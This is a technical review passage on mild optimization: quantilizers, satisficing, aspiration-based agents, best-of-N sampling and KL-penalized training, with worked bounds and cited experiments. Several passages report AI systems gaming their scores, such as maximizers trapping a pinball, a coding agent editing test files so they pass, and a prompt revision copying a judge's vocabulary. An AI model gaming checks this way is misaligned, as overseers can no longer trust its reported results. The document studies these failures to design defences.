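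The second reading also shows when quantilization is unnecessary. *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at AI Safety Camp, notes that maximizing expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function. Such an agent would already have lowered its estimate of the suspicious plan to allow for the chance that the plan's score was wrong. Quantilization is for designers who cannot give an agent such beliefs and can say only that the score is usually about right.

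### When hidden effects can also be good

Carey asks what happens when the assumption of non-negative hidden cost fails. He defines a *robust reward problem*, which has four parts:

- a set of possible actions, which can be whole plans
- an explicit reward, which is the score given to the system
- a set of possible implicit rewards, which are effects the designer cares about but did not include in the score
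- a distribution of human demonstrations, which serves as the base distribution.

True performance is the explicit reward plus the implicit reward, which can be positive or negative (hidden harm, for example). The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if their average implicit reward is at least −*k*. The designer may therefore leave something out of the explicit reward as long as the demonstrators usually get it right.

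Carey compares the performance different methods can guarantee in three cases. In the table, *m* is a plan's largest possible hidden benefit and *L* is its largest possible hidden loss.

| What the designer knows | Method with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden benefits are at most *m*, losses have no limit | Quantilization | Average score of the quantilizer − *k*/*q* − *m*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
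| Hidden losses are at most *L*, benefits have no limit | Maximization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − *L*, or average score of the demonstrations − *k* |
| Neither has a limit | Imitation | Average score of the demonstrations − *k* |

If *m* is zero, the first row is Taylor's original result. Even small benefits weaken that result considerably. Suppose 99% of the base distribution has a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% has a hidden loss of 99. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look adequate. If the harmful 1% also has the highest scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% loses 99 every time. The formula gives the same figure when *k* is 0 and *m* is 1.

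When losses have a limit but benefits do not, a quantilizer may perform worse than both maximization and imitation. It gives no probability to plans below its cut, so all the hidden benefits could belong to those plans while every plan it might choose has the full loss *L*. Its guarantee is then its average score minus *L*. A maximizer has a better guarantee because it faces the same loss and has a higher score. This case fits tasks where the worst outcome is tolerable. If a pass is worth 1 and no plan can lose more than 0.5, a maximizer that finds a passing plan is sure of at least 0.5. If *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, the maximizer's guarantee is useless and imitation is the better choice.

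If losses and benefits can be arbitrarily large, every departure from the base distribution is risky, and only imitation avoids this risk. Any method that selects among plans makes some more likely and others less likely than they were in the base distribution. In the demonstrations, an enormous loss on a plan the method makes more likely can be offset by an enormous benefit on one it makes less likely. The demonstrations would then have an acceptable average, while the method's own average could be arbitrarily bad.

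The designer can avoid the problem of hidden benefits by defining hidden cost as how much worse a plan is than doing nothing, with all benefits counted as zero. Hidden cost is then never negative, so Taylor's bound applies. But the average hidden cost over the base distribution may be much higher, because benefits no longer offset harm. If ordinary actions often have very large good and bad effects through long chains of consequences, the bound may be too high to be useful.

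The assumptions behind quantilization are fairly reasonable for a narrow task with an experienced demonstrator. A trading system, for example, is unlikely to produce a large benefit that its profits do not show, but it can do plenty of hidden damage. The assumptions are harder to defend for a system that acts freely over a long period, because the demonstrators' work may have valuable side effects that nobody has recorded. Selecting for a high score could remove these side effects, and counting harmful plans would not reveal the loss.

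### Where harmful plans rank

The 1/*q* bound holds wherever the harmful plans rank, but their rank determines whether quantilization is worth using. It works best when most plans score poorly and do little harm, a smaller group scores well and does little harm, and a very small group at the top scores slightly better and does a great deal of harm. The worst ranking in the earlier table has this form. With *q* at 2%, the system chooses from a pool that contains all the good plans and only a small share of harmful ones, so it gets nearly the whole benefit of selection with little of the risk.

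A poor choice of *q* can lose this advantage. If *q* is too large, the system mostly draws mediocre plans. At *q* = 10% in the example, it fails 80% of the time. If *q* is too small, only the harmful group at the top is left. With the worst ranking, all 50 plans remaining at *q* = 0.05% are harmful. The designer cannot see hidden cost, and so cannot tell from the scores alone where the harmful group begins.

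The problem is more serious when only harmful plans can get a high score. Suppose the 1,950 harmless passing plans did not exist, so only the 50 harmful ones could pass. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.05% would do harm every time. With *q* = 2% it would do harm less often, but it would succeed only 2.5% of the time. No value of *q* produces a harmless success, because the base distribution contains none. The designer needs a better score or a different source of plans.

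Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that, for training methods in general, weaker optimization does not repair an inherently unreliable reward signal. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that common defences against reward hacking, such as KL penalties and early stopping, limit how much reward a system can gain but cannot distinguish a system that earned its reward from one that exploited a flaw. A quantilizer has the same limitation because, above the cut, it raises the probability of harmful and harmless plans by the same factor.

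Harmful plans can also be common because there are many ways to carry out the same shortcut. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues discuss this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), where a "corrupt" state is one in which the system observes a higher reward than it really earns. If a single corrupt state has many routes into and out of it, many different policies will score highly. Sampling among these policies does not help, because they all get their reward from that state.

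Everitt and colleagues propose grouping policies by the states that supply their reward, then sampling in proportion to the number of states in each group. This makes a policy that earns its reward in many states more likely to be chosen than one that depends on a single state. They say the full method is impractical because it would have to estimate the value of every policy. In code, too, many policies can get their reward from the same source. If an agent can edit a test file in a thousand slightly different ways, those programs together may take up a large share of the base distribution, even if each is rare.

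### Tests on simple tasks

Everitt and colleagues ran an early test of a close relative of the quantilizer, an agent that uses a fixed reward threshold instead of a fixed fraction. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches the threshold, and stays there. They prove that if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the average loss per step to about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that at least 3.2% of all states qualify at that threshold, so at most 3.2% of the qualifying states are corrupt.

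The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. All other tiles were worth 0.1. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps, using thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The comparison agent used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method for maximizing reward.

| Goal tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, quantilizing agent, worst to best threshold |
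|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent did much better on average, and it improved as the number of good alternatives grew. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected from an agent that picks one tile and stays there.

The result for a single goal tile is harder to explain. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, one good and one corrupt, so an agent choosing randomly between them should average about 0.45. The agent came close to that only with the lowest threshold. With the highest, it averaged 0.05, so it must have spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile instead of choosing evenly between the two.

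Carey's experiments in 2019 used human demonstrations and more complex tasks. He modified three standard environments so that the score differed from true performance:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The score rewarded it for being far to the right at each step.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should move forward for as long as possible without falling. The score was its average forward lean.
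- In Video Pinball, the score was the ordinary game score. True performance subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and keeps earning points.

Carey trained a neural network to imitate all the demonstrations for each task. For the quantilizers, he trained networks on only the highest-scoring 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of them. He also trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the score, using a different algorithm for each task.

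| Task | Demonstrations | Quantilizers compared with the maximizer | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Better | Much better at *q* = 1%, little different at larger *q* |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Better | Somewhat worse |

The Hopper figure is the total that Carey reports, although his counts for the two people who recorded the demonstrations add up to 3,735.

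All three maximizers exploited the flaw in their score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers avoided the worst of this exploitation and had higher true performance than the maximizers in every task. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but the maximizers were the only baseline it beat in all three tasks. Imitation, which does no selection, did somewhat better than quantilization in two of the three.

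Quantilization did best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee, a result that theory did not predict. It had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one task where hidden effects had an upper limit, because the penalty there could never be better than zero. Quantilization probably did well in Hopper because forward lean correlated with true performance in the human demonstrations, so the top 1% by lean were also better demonstrations to copy.

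The amount of data may also have mattered. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network trained on four games may play badly for reasons unrelated to hidden harm.

Using trained networks also weakens the link between these results and the guarantee. The 1/*q* bound applies to a system that samples from the true top fraction of the base distribution. Carey's networks only approximated that fraction from a limited number of examples, and he acknowledges that approximation errors could compromise the guarantee. A network may act in ways that no demonstrator did, and for those plans the probability ratio has no limit. The version that draws 1,000 complete plans and picks one of the best 10 avoids this weakness, but it requires a way to score plans before carrying them out.

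The experiments tested flaws that a maximizer exploits almost every time. They did not include rare catastrophic plans or measure how often such plans occur at different values of *q*, so they do not test figures like one in ten thousand.

Carey's study appears to remain the most direct test of quantilization against both imitation and maximization. Other work, before and since, has been mainly theoretical. In 2018, Kosoy showed that a quantilizing policy for a certain class of sequential decision problems can be found in polynomial time, so finding one is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. The 2023 AI Safety Camp group set out to study variants of the quantilizer but spent most of its time on the foundations of agency and on toy examples. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different defence against reward hacking, mentions quantilization only as one of several alternatives.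 *Quantilization*, a LessWrong topic page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

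## Satisficing: accepting any plan that reaches a threshold

Unlike a quantilizer, which keeps a fixed share of plans, a satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a fixed score. The idea is older than AI safety. Economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a house seller who considers any price above $15,000 satisfactory and accepts the first offer that exceeds it. Someone might have offered $25,000 a week later, but the seller has to answer each offer before the next one arrives. Psychologists call such a minimum an *aspiration level*.

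Simon wanted a realistic account of how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next 16 moves. By looking only for clearly won positions, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, survey more than 60 years of later research and conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimization when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not. Satisficing was originally meant to save effort, though, and a plan that is quick to find may still be harmful.

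### Three rules that share the name

People use "satisficing" for at least three different rules:

- *Random satisficing* draws plans from the base distribution until one reaches the threshold, then carries out that plan.
- *First-found satisficing* runs some kind of search and carries out the first adequate plan it finds.
- *Capped maximization* gives the same value to every outcome that reaches the threshold, then picks the plan most likely to produce such an outcome.

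Suppose a trading system has to earn $1 million in a year, and a plan passes the success check if the system forecasts at least a 95% chance that it will reach this target. As in the numerical example, 2,000 of every 100,000 plans pass, and 50 of those are harmful. The harmful plans bet on falling prices and then set off a crash, which gives them a 99.9% chance of reaching the target. No harmless plan has a chance above 99%.

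| Rule | Chance of choosing a harmful plan | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random satisficing | 2.5% | 50 |
| First-found satisficing | 0% to 100%, depending on the search | No general limit |
| Capped maximization | 100% | No general limit |

### Random satisficing as quantilization

A random satisficer carries out plan *x* if *x* reaches the threshold and is the first such plan it draws. The chance that *x* is the first draw is γ(*x*). The chance that the first draw fails and the second is *x* is (1 − *s*) × γ(*x*), and so on for later draws. These chances add up to:

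γ(*x*) × [1 + (1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)² + …] = γ(*x*)/*s*

A quantilizer with *q* equal to *s* gives plan *x* the same probability as random satisficing does, so the 1/*q* bound also applies to random satisficing. In the trading example, its expected hidden cost is at most 50 times the base average.

The designer of a quantilizer chooses *q* and accepts whatever scores result, while the designer of a satisficer chooses the threshold, which determines *q*. If the trading firm raises its target to an amount that only one plan in 10,000 is likely to earn, the bound rises from 50 to 10,000, even though the selection rule is the same.

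If the pass rate is *s*, a random satisficer needs 1/*s* draws on average to find an adequate plan, and it can make any plan at most 1/*s* times likelier than in the base distribution. An operator who sees the system discard thousands of plans therefore knows that the guarantee has become weak. The operator can also make the system give up after *N* draws. No plan can then become more than *N* times likelier, whatever the pass rate, but the system will often return nothing on a hard task.

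### The order of search

First-found satisficing has no such bound because the order of the search determines which plan the system carries out. If the search always examines plans in the same order, the system always chooses the same plan, however rare that plan is in the base distribution. In his account of chess players, Simon similarly wrote that when several moves force a checkmate, it is hard to predict which one a player will choose because no theory predicts the order in which the player will examine them.

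In an AI system, the search algorithm determines the order in which plans are considered. A coding agent that tries the smallest edits first may find a one-line change to a test file that makes the tests pass long before it finds a real repair. An agent that starts with repairs engineers have approved in the past may find a harmless one first. First-found satisficing can therefore be safer than random satisficing, but only because of the search order, which the designer has to examine separately from the threshold.

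A satisficer becomes a maximizer if it considers plans in certain orders. If a program sorts its candidates from the highest score down and takes the first one above the threshold, it always takes the best. According to LessWrong, a system's reasoning has many steps at which taking the highest-ranking solution would be just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one.

First-found satisficing permits any plan that reaches the threshold, including one that turns the system into a maximizer. "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", the title of a 2015 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, fits this rule well. The post is listed on LessWrong's *Satisficer* topic page.

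### Capped goals

Under capped maximization, the trading system gains nothing by earning $2 million instead of $1 million, but it still gains by making the $1 million more certain. It therefore prefers a plan that causes a crash if the crash raises its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, just as the car-painting system prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance.

A lower target does not solve the problem. If the system only has to earn $1,000, thousands of ordinary plans may be almost certain to succeed, but it will still choose whichever plan is most likely to succeed, even if only by a little. According to LessWrong, if using more energy always made success slightly more likely, the system would use all the energy it could obtain.

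The improvement suggested on LessWrong is to accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. The trading example uses this check, which treats a 96% chance of success and a 99.9% chance as equally good. The rule allows mild plans but does not require them, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes. The designer still has to decide how the system chooses among the plans that pass.

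### Harmful plans that reach the threshold

A threshold removes the reward for extreme success. Once a trading plan is likely enough to earn $1 million, the system has no reason to prefer or avoid a plan that crashes the market to earn $50 million. Random satisficing does less harm than maximization in the example only because most of the passing plans are harmless.

In the LessWrong entry's similar example of the pink car, a mild optimizer might find a solution without trying very hard and still fill galaxies with pink cars. The entry therefore recommends combining mild optimization with a small, achievable goal and a *low-impact* penalty, which lowers a plan's score for side effects. Mild optimization also makes the penalty more reliable, because a system that reduces its impact as far as possible will tend to find any flaw in how the designer measures impact, and a mild optimizer is less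 likely to.

Defenders of satisficing can reply that many ordinary plans qualify if the threshold is easy to reach. Suppose the firm lowers its profit target until 20% of the base distribution passes. Even if every harmful plan passes, random satisficing chooses one at most 0.5% of the time. If half of the base distribution passes, it chooses one at most 0.2% of the time, only twice the base rate. The satisficer still carries out only plans that pass, unlike a quantilizer with a *q* larger than the pass rate, but the firm makes less profit.

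This reply is strong for random satisficing on tasks where a modest result is useful. It is weaker for first-found satisficing, where an easy threshold ends the search sooner, because that helps mainly if the search begins with ordinary plans rather than strange ones. The reply fails for capped maximization and for tasks with no modest version, such as proving a difficult theorem.

Sometimes the designer can make the task easier instead of lowering the target. Armstrong suggested this for a system that must make one paperclip and gets no credit for a second. The designer would give it manipulator arms and simple machinery for melting steel, so that at least one safe plan was very likely to work. Many similar plans would probably also work, so a random choice among high-scoring plans would usually be safe. The designer has to predict correctly that the safe plan exists, which is plausible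 for a paperclip because people already know how to make one.

A threshold can also be too high for any available plan to reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The rule values each option by multiplying its share of past trials by its payoff minus the threshold. When every option falls short of the threshold, trying an option more often lowers its value and pushes the system towards another, so exploration does not settle.

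Simon's remedy was an aspiration level that changes with experience. It falls when satisfactory options are hard to find and rises when they are easy. Lowering the threshold makes more plans eligible, which strengthens the 1/*q* bound, while raising it weakens the bound. A system that raised its threshold as it became more capable would move steadily towards maximization, so a designer concerned about hidden harm has good reason to allow only downward changes.

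### Plans close to the maximum

Armstrong also suggested a variant of the quantilizer that chooses among plans that score within some percentage of the maximum. If it samples plans according to their base probabilities, this is random satisficing with a threshold that depends on the best available plan. The designer does not choose the effective *q* directly, because it is the share of the base distribution that scores within that percentage.

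The variant works well when good, ordinary plans score almost as high as the best one. Suppose the 1,950 harmless passing plans score between 95 and 100, the 50 harmful ones score 105, and all other plans score below 50. A system that accepts any plan within 10% of the maximum has a threshold of 94.5. It chooses among all 2,000 passing plans, so it always succeeds and does harm 2.5% of the time. A quantilizer does as well only if the designer happens to set *q* near 2%.

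If the harmful plans score 200 instead, the threshold rises to 180. Only harmful plans then qualify, so the variant does harm every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 2% still does harm 2.5% of the time, because the plans rank in the same order as before. A single extreme plan is enough to make the variant fail this way. The variant then acts like a quantilizer whose *q* is that plan's base probability, which may be one in a million or less.

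The variant also depends on how the designer defines the score. Suppose a trading account starts with $50 million and the best plan earns $2 million. If the score is the profit, a plan must earn at least $1.8 million to be within 10% of the maximum. If the score is the final balance, a plan that earns nothing also qualifies, because $50 million is within 4% of $52 million. A quantilizer uses the score only to rank plans, and the ranking is the same for both scores.

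A score with a known upper limit makes the variant safer, because no harmful plan can raise the threshold beyond what harmless plans can reach. The system also doesn't have to search for the most extreme plan to set the threshold. With a pass/fail check, the variant is identical to random satisficing as long as at least one plan passes.

### Aspiration-based agents

An *aspiration-based agent* aims for a result within an acceptable range, instead of any result above a minimum. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has developed this approach with colleagues. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer and colleagues give the agent several measures of its results and a set of acceptable totals. The agent must make the expected totals fall within that set. For example, it might have to buy ten apples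 or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each.

At each step, the agent first picks an action freely. If that action alone would take the expected total outside the acceptable range, the agent randomizes between it and an action that pulls the average back. Suppose expected profit has to be between $1 million and $1.1 million. The agent's free choice has an expected profit of $1.4 million, and a counteracting action has one of $0.8 million. The agent can take its free choice half the time, because the average is then $1.1 million. The agent remembers which totals it still has to achieve and repeats the process at the next step.

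Dima and colleagues prove that the method keeps the expected totals within the set whenever this is possible. The proof covers finite environments in which the agent knows the probability of each outcome and can never return to an earlier state. The upper end of the range excludes policies with extremely high average profits, which an ordinary threshold would accept, but it does not exclude a plan that earns $1.05 million by causing a crash.

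The guarantee also concerns averages, so a plan with a 1% chance of earning $105 million and a 99% chance of earning nothing has an acceptable expected profit. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that reduce this variation. A designer can also include the probability of a bad event among the measures and require it to stay below a limit. This directly protects against a crash, but only if somebody has thought of crashes and can predict them, and then the harm is no longer hidden.

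The only protection against other harm is the agent's freedom to choose among adequate actions. Dima and colleagues argue that choosing at random is a useful safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. They also propose favouring actions similar to a default policy, perhaps one learned from humans, and avoiding states from which the agent could make the environment very unpredictable. They advise against taking any of these criteria to an extreme, since that would bring back the problems of maximization.

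As with random satisficing, a random choice is safe only if harmful actions are rare among those available. The method does not limit probability ratios, and the paper does not measure hidden harm. Its experiments measured how many steps the algorithm needed to find suitable starting policies in small random environments.

### Thresholds for language-model outputs

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models but puts the threshold on safety instead of the task. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while requiring the average of another, such as harmlessness, to reach a minimum. It also penalizes moving far from the original model. For each token (a word or part of a word), SITAlign samples ten candidates and estimates how the finished response would score on both measures with each. It then raises the probability of candidates with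 better estimated scores.

The paper supports using a threshold by comparing a harmlessness score with GPT-4's judgements of responses from a small language model. The scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. A threshold of −12 could therefore still admit many responses that GPT-4 considers harmful. In the main test, again with GPT-4 as judge, SITAlign beat a method that maximizes a weighted combination of scores by 22.3% on helpfulness but did worse on harmlessness.

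The paper proves limits on how far SITAlign falls short of the ideal solution to its own problem and on its KL divergence from the original model. The second limit becomes looser as responses get longer. Neither limit concerns hidden harm. The experiments did not measure it either, because a harm that both the scoring model and GPT-4 overlooked would not appear in the results. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization of a flawed score. SITAlign may not avoid that problem, since it still maximizes helpfulness.

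An average requirement also lets very safe responses compensate for unsafe ones. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim for a stricter guarantee, that the probability of a safe response approaches one. Their method, InferenceGuard, tracks the safety constraints while the model generates a response. They report that it produced safe responses more reliably than earlier methods of this type. The guarantee covers only harm that the constraints describe, so a response with an undetected security flaw could satisfy them all.

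## Bounded search: best-of-N sampling and KL penalties

A satisficer limits how good a plan has to be, while bounded search limits the search itself. Best-of-*N* sampling limits the number of plans the system draws, and a KL penalty discourages the system from moving far from its base distribution. Developers use both methods with language models, so there is much more experimental evidence about them than about quantilizers.

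### Why the source of the candidates matters

Limiting the number of plans a system examines reduces hidden harm only if those plans come from the base distribution. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, each made by a coin toss under the base distribution. One of the roughly one million possible plans is catastrophic, and the score happens to rise by one point for every decision that matches it.

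A system that scores 21 random plans has about a 0.002% chance of finding the catastrophic one. Another system starts from a random plan, reverses one decision at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. It also scores only 21 plans, but it reaches the catastrophic plan every time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a directed search of this kind against a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how highly people would rate a text. The search program repeatedly replaced tokens to raise the reward. After 1,000 rounds, the highest-reward text it had found had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the language model Llama 2-chat, so no realistic number of samples from Llama 2-chat would have produced it.

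Revising a prompt is also a directed search, because each revision changes the distribution of later outputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which one revision raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary into the prompt, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Limiting the number of edits would not have prevented this, since one was enough.

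Even with plain sampling, developers have to know which distribution the samples come from. If earlier training optimized the model for the same score, best-of-*N* limits only the selection that sampling adds. Harmful plans may already be much more common in that model's outputs than in the original model's.

### How best-of-*N* limits the probability ratio

Best-of-*N* can return plan *x* only if at least one of the *N* draws is *x*. Each draw is *x* with probability γ(*x*), so:

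π(*x*) ≤ 1 − (1 − γ(*x*))ᴺ ≤ *N* × γ(*x*)

No plan therefore becomes more than *N* times as likely as in the base distribution. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the middle expression to estimate KL divergence. As with a quantilizer, this limit means that the expected hidden cost is at most *N* times the base average, provided hidden cost is never negative.

The proof does not use the score, so the same limit applies to any rule for choosing among the *N* draws, even one that always picks the most harmful plan.

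The KL divergence follows from the rank of the chosen plan. Let *u* be the share of the base distribution that scores below a plan, and assume that there are no ties. All *N* draws rank below *u* with probability *u*ᴺ, so the best draw has a probability density of *N* × *u*ᴺ⁻¹ at rank *u*. The base distribution has a density of 1 at every rank, so this is also the probability ratio. KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm:

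KL = ln *N* + (*N* − 1) × (average of ln *u*) = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

The last step holds because ln *u* averages −1/*N* for the best of *N* draws. When plans can tie, the formula gives an upper bound.

A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N* has the same limit on the probability ratio. The table compares the two methods at *N* = 100.

| Measure | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 100 |
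| Average rank of the chosen plan | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Chance of a plan outside the top 1% | 37% | 0% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |

The quantilizer has a higher average rank than best-of-100 because it makes every plan in the top 1% exactly 100 times more likely. Best-of-100 comes close to that factor only for the very highest-ranked plans. The factor is about 37 at the 99th percentile, and plans below about the 95th percentile become less likely than they were before selection. In 37% of runs, none of the 100 draws is in the top 1%.

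Best-of-100 needs only 100 draws, a tenth as many as the sampling version of the quantilizer described earlier, which picks one of the best 10 out of 1,000 plans at random.

In the numerical example, at least one of 100 draws passes the check in 87% of runs. Best-of-100 returns a harmful passing plan in about 2.2% of all runs, or 2.5% of the runs that return a passing plan. In the 13% of runs where no draw passes, it returns a failing plan, which adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the rate of harm.

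The next table gives the chance of returning a harmful plan that passes. In the "worst ranking" column, the score is graded and ranks the 50 harmful passing plans above everything else.

| Draws | Chance of success | Harm, pass/fail check | Harm, worst ranking | Bound from *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.46% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 87% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 5% |
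| 1,000 | 100% | 2.5% | 39% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 2.5% | 99% | None |

Drawing more than a few hundred plans changes almost nothing with a pass/fail check, but it can be very dangerous with a graded score, because the system keeps finding rarer plans with higher scores when the success rate is already close to 100%.

### KL-penalized reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues give the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In the notation used here, training tries to maximize:

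average score − λ × KL(π‖γ)

The best possible policy follows the exponential formula from Gans's example, γ(*x*) × exp(score/λ)/*Z*, where the constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Marklund and colleagues prove this by rewriting the objective. If π* is the policy given by the formula, then for any other policy π:

average score − λ × KL(π‖γ) = λ ln *Z* − λ × KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a quantity that is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*, so no other policy can do better.

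With a pass/fail check worth 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing plan by the same factor. At λ = 0.2, the ideal policy in the numerical example passes 75% of the time and carries out a harmful plan that passes 1.9% of the time. As with best-of-*N*, 2.5% of its successes are harmful.

Graded scores are riskier because the factor grows exponentially with the score. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by *R*, no plan becomes more than exp(*R*/λ) times as likely as before. For scores between 0 and 1, this limit is about 148 at λ = 0.2 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. There is no such limit if scores can be arbitrarily high.

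Unlike best-of-*N*, training also gradually changes the distribution it samples from. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, and over many updates the model can reach responses that the original model would almost never have produced. The KL penalty discourages this shift, but it does not limit the search to a fixed number of draws from the original distribution, as best-of-*N* does.

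### Why a limit on the average is weaker

A quantilizer with *q* = 1% has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Suppose another system may use any policy within 4.6 nats of the same base distribution. It can give about 38% probability to a catastrophic plan whose base probability is one in a million, and scale down all other plans in proportion. If *p* is the new probability of the catastrophic plan, the divergence is:

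*p* ln(*p*/0.000001) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/0.999999]

At *p* = 0.38, this comes to about 4.6 nats. The quantilizer gives the catastrophic plan at most a 0.01% chance.

If all other plans had the same score, the 38% policy would be the KL-penalized optimum only if the catastrophic plan scored about 13.3λ higher. The penalty therefore protects against rare plans with moderately inflated scores but not extremely inflated ones.

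To hold the catastrophic plan's probability to 0.01%, a developer would have to set the KL limit at about 0.00036 nats. Under that limit, a system could raise its pass rate in the numerical example only from 2% to about 2.4%.

Wahi gives a more general guarantee for a score whose error lies in an interval of known width *M*. A system's average error can differ from the base average by at most *M* × √(KL/2). At a KL of 4.6 nats, this limit is about 1.5*M*, which is useless because the average can't change by more than *M* anyway.

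In language-model training, the KL divergence is usually an average over prompts too. A model with an average divergence of 0.1 nats could behave exactly like the base model on 99% of prompts and diverge from it by 10 nats on each of the rest. On those prompts, it could always give a response that the base model would produce only once in 22,000 attempts.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The damage a KL limit allows depends on how quickly high scores become rare in the base distribution. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of exceeding a given score falls at least exponentially as the score rises. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, it falls slower than exponentially.

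Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. One such policy raises the total probability of plans scoring above a high threshold *t* to 10/*t*. These plans then contribute more than 10 to the average score. The table shows the KL divergence for two base distributions, one in which the share of plans scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³ and another in which it is *e*⁻ᵗ.

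| Threshold *t* | New probability of scoring above *t* | KL, heavy tail (1/*t*³) | KL, light tail (*e*⁻ᵗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The KL divergence stays close to 10 nats with the light tail but falls towards zero with the heavy tail, because the extreme plans there score so highly that the system hardly ever has to use them. In the last row, the extreme plans are ten trillion times more likely than in the base distribution, but the system still behaves normally 99.999% of the time, and a tester who examined 1,000 of its plans would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

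Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the score becomes arbitrarily high but the true value is no better than under the base distribution. Here "catastrophic" means only that optimization has achieved nothing. The plans with extreme scores might be harmless nonsense, but the KL limit would allow them even if they were disastrous.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence grow during training, which might still produce real improvement. They are more worried about the practice, used by some developers, of holding the KL divergence at a fixed value during training. A model trained this way can raise its score by improving its ordinary responses, by exploiting errors more often, or by exploiting more extreme errors. They argue that once the average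 score is high, the model gains most from extreme errors and gives up quality so that it can exploit them at the same KL divergence.

The results are more encouraging for light-tailed errors. If a plan's score is its true value plus an independent, light-tailed error, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises average true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for random satisficing, in which a system chooses at random among plans that score above a rising threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, the average true value of the chosen plans falls back to the base average as the threshold rises.

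The encouraging results depend heavily on the error being independent of true value. In one counterexample, true value has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 for plans with a true value between −1 and 1, and the score measures all other plans correctly. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the plans above it approaches zero, the average for all plans, because nearly all the very high scores belong to plans in the middle range with large errors.

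In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

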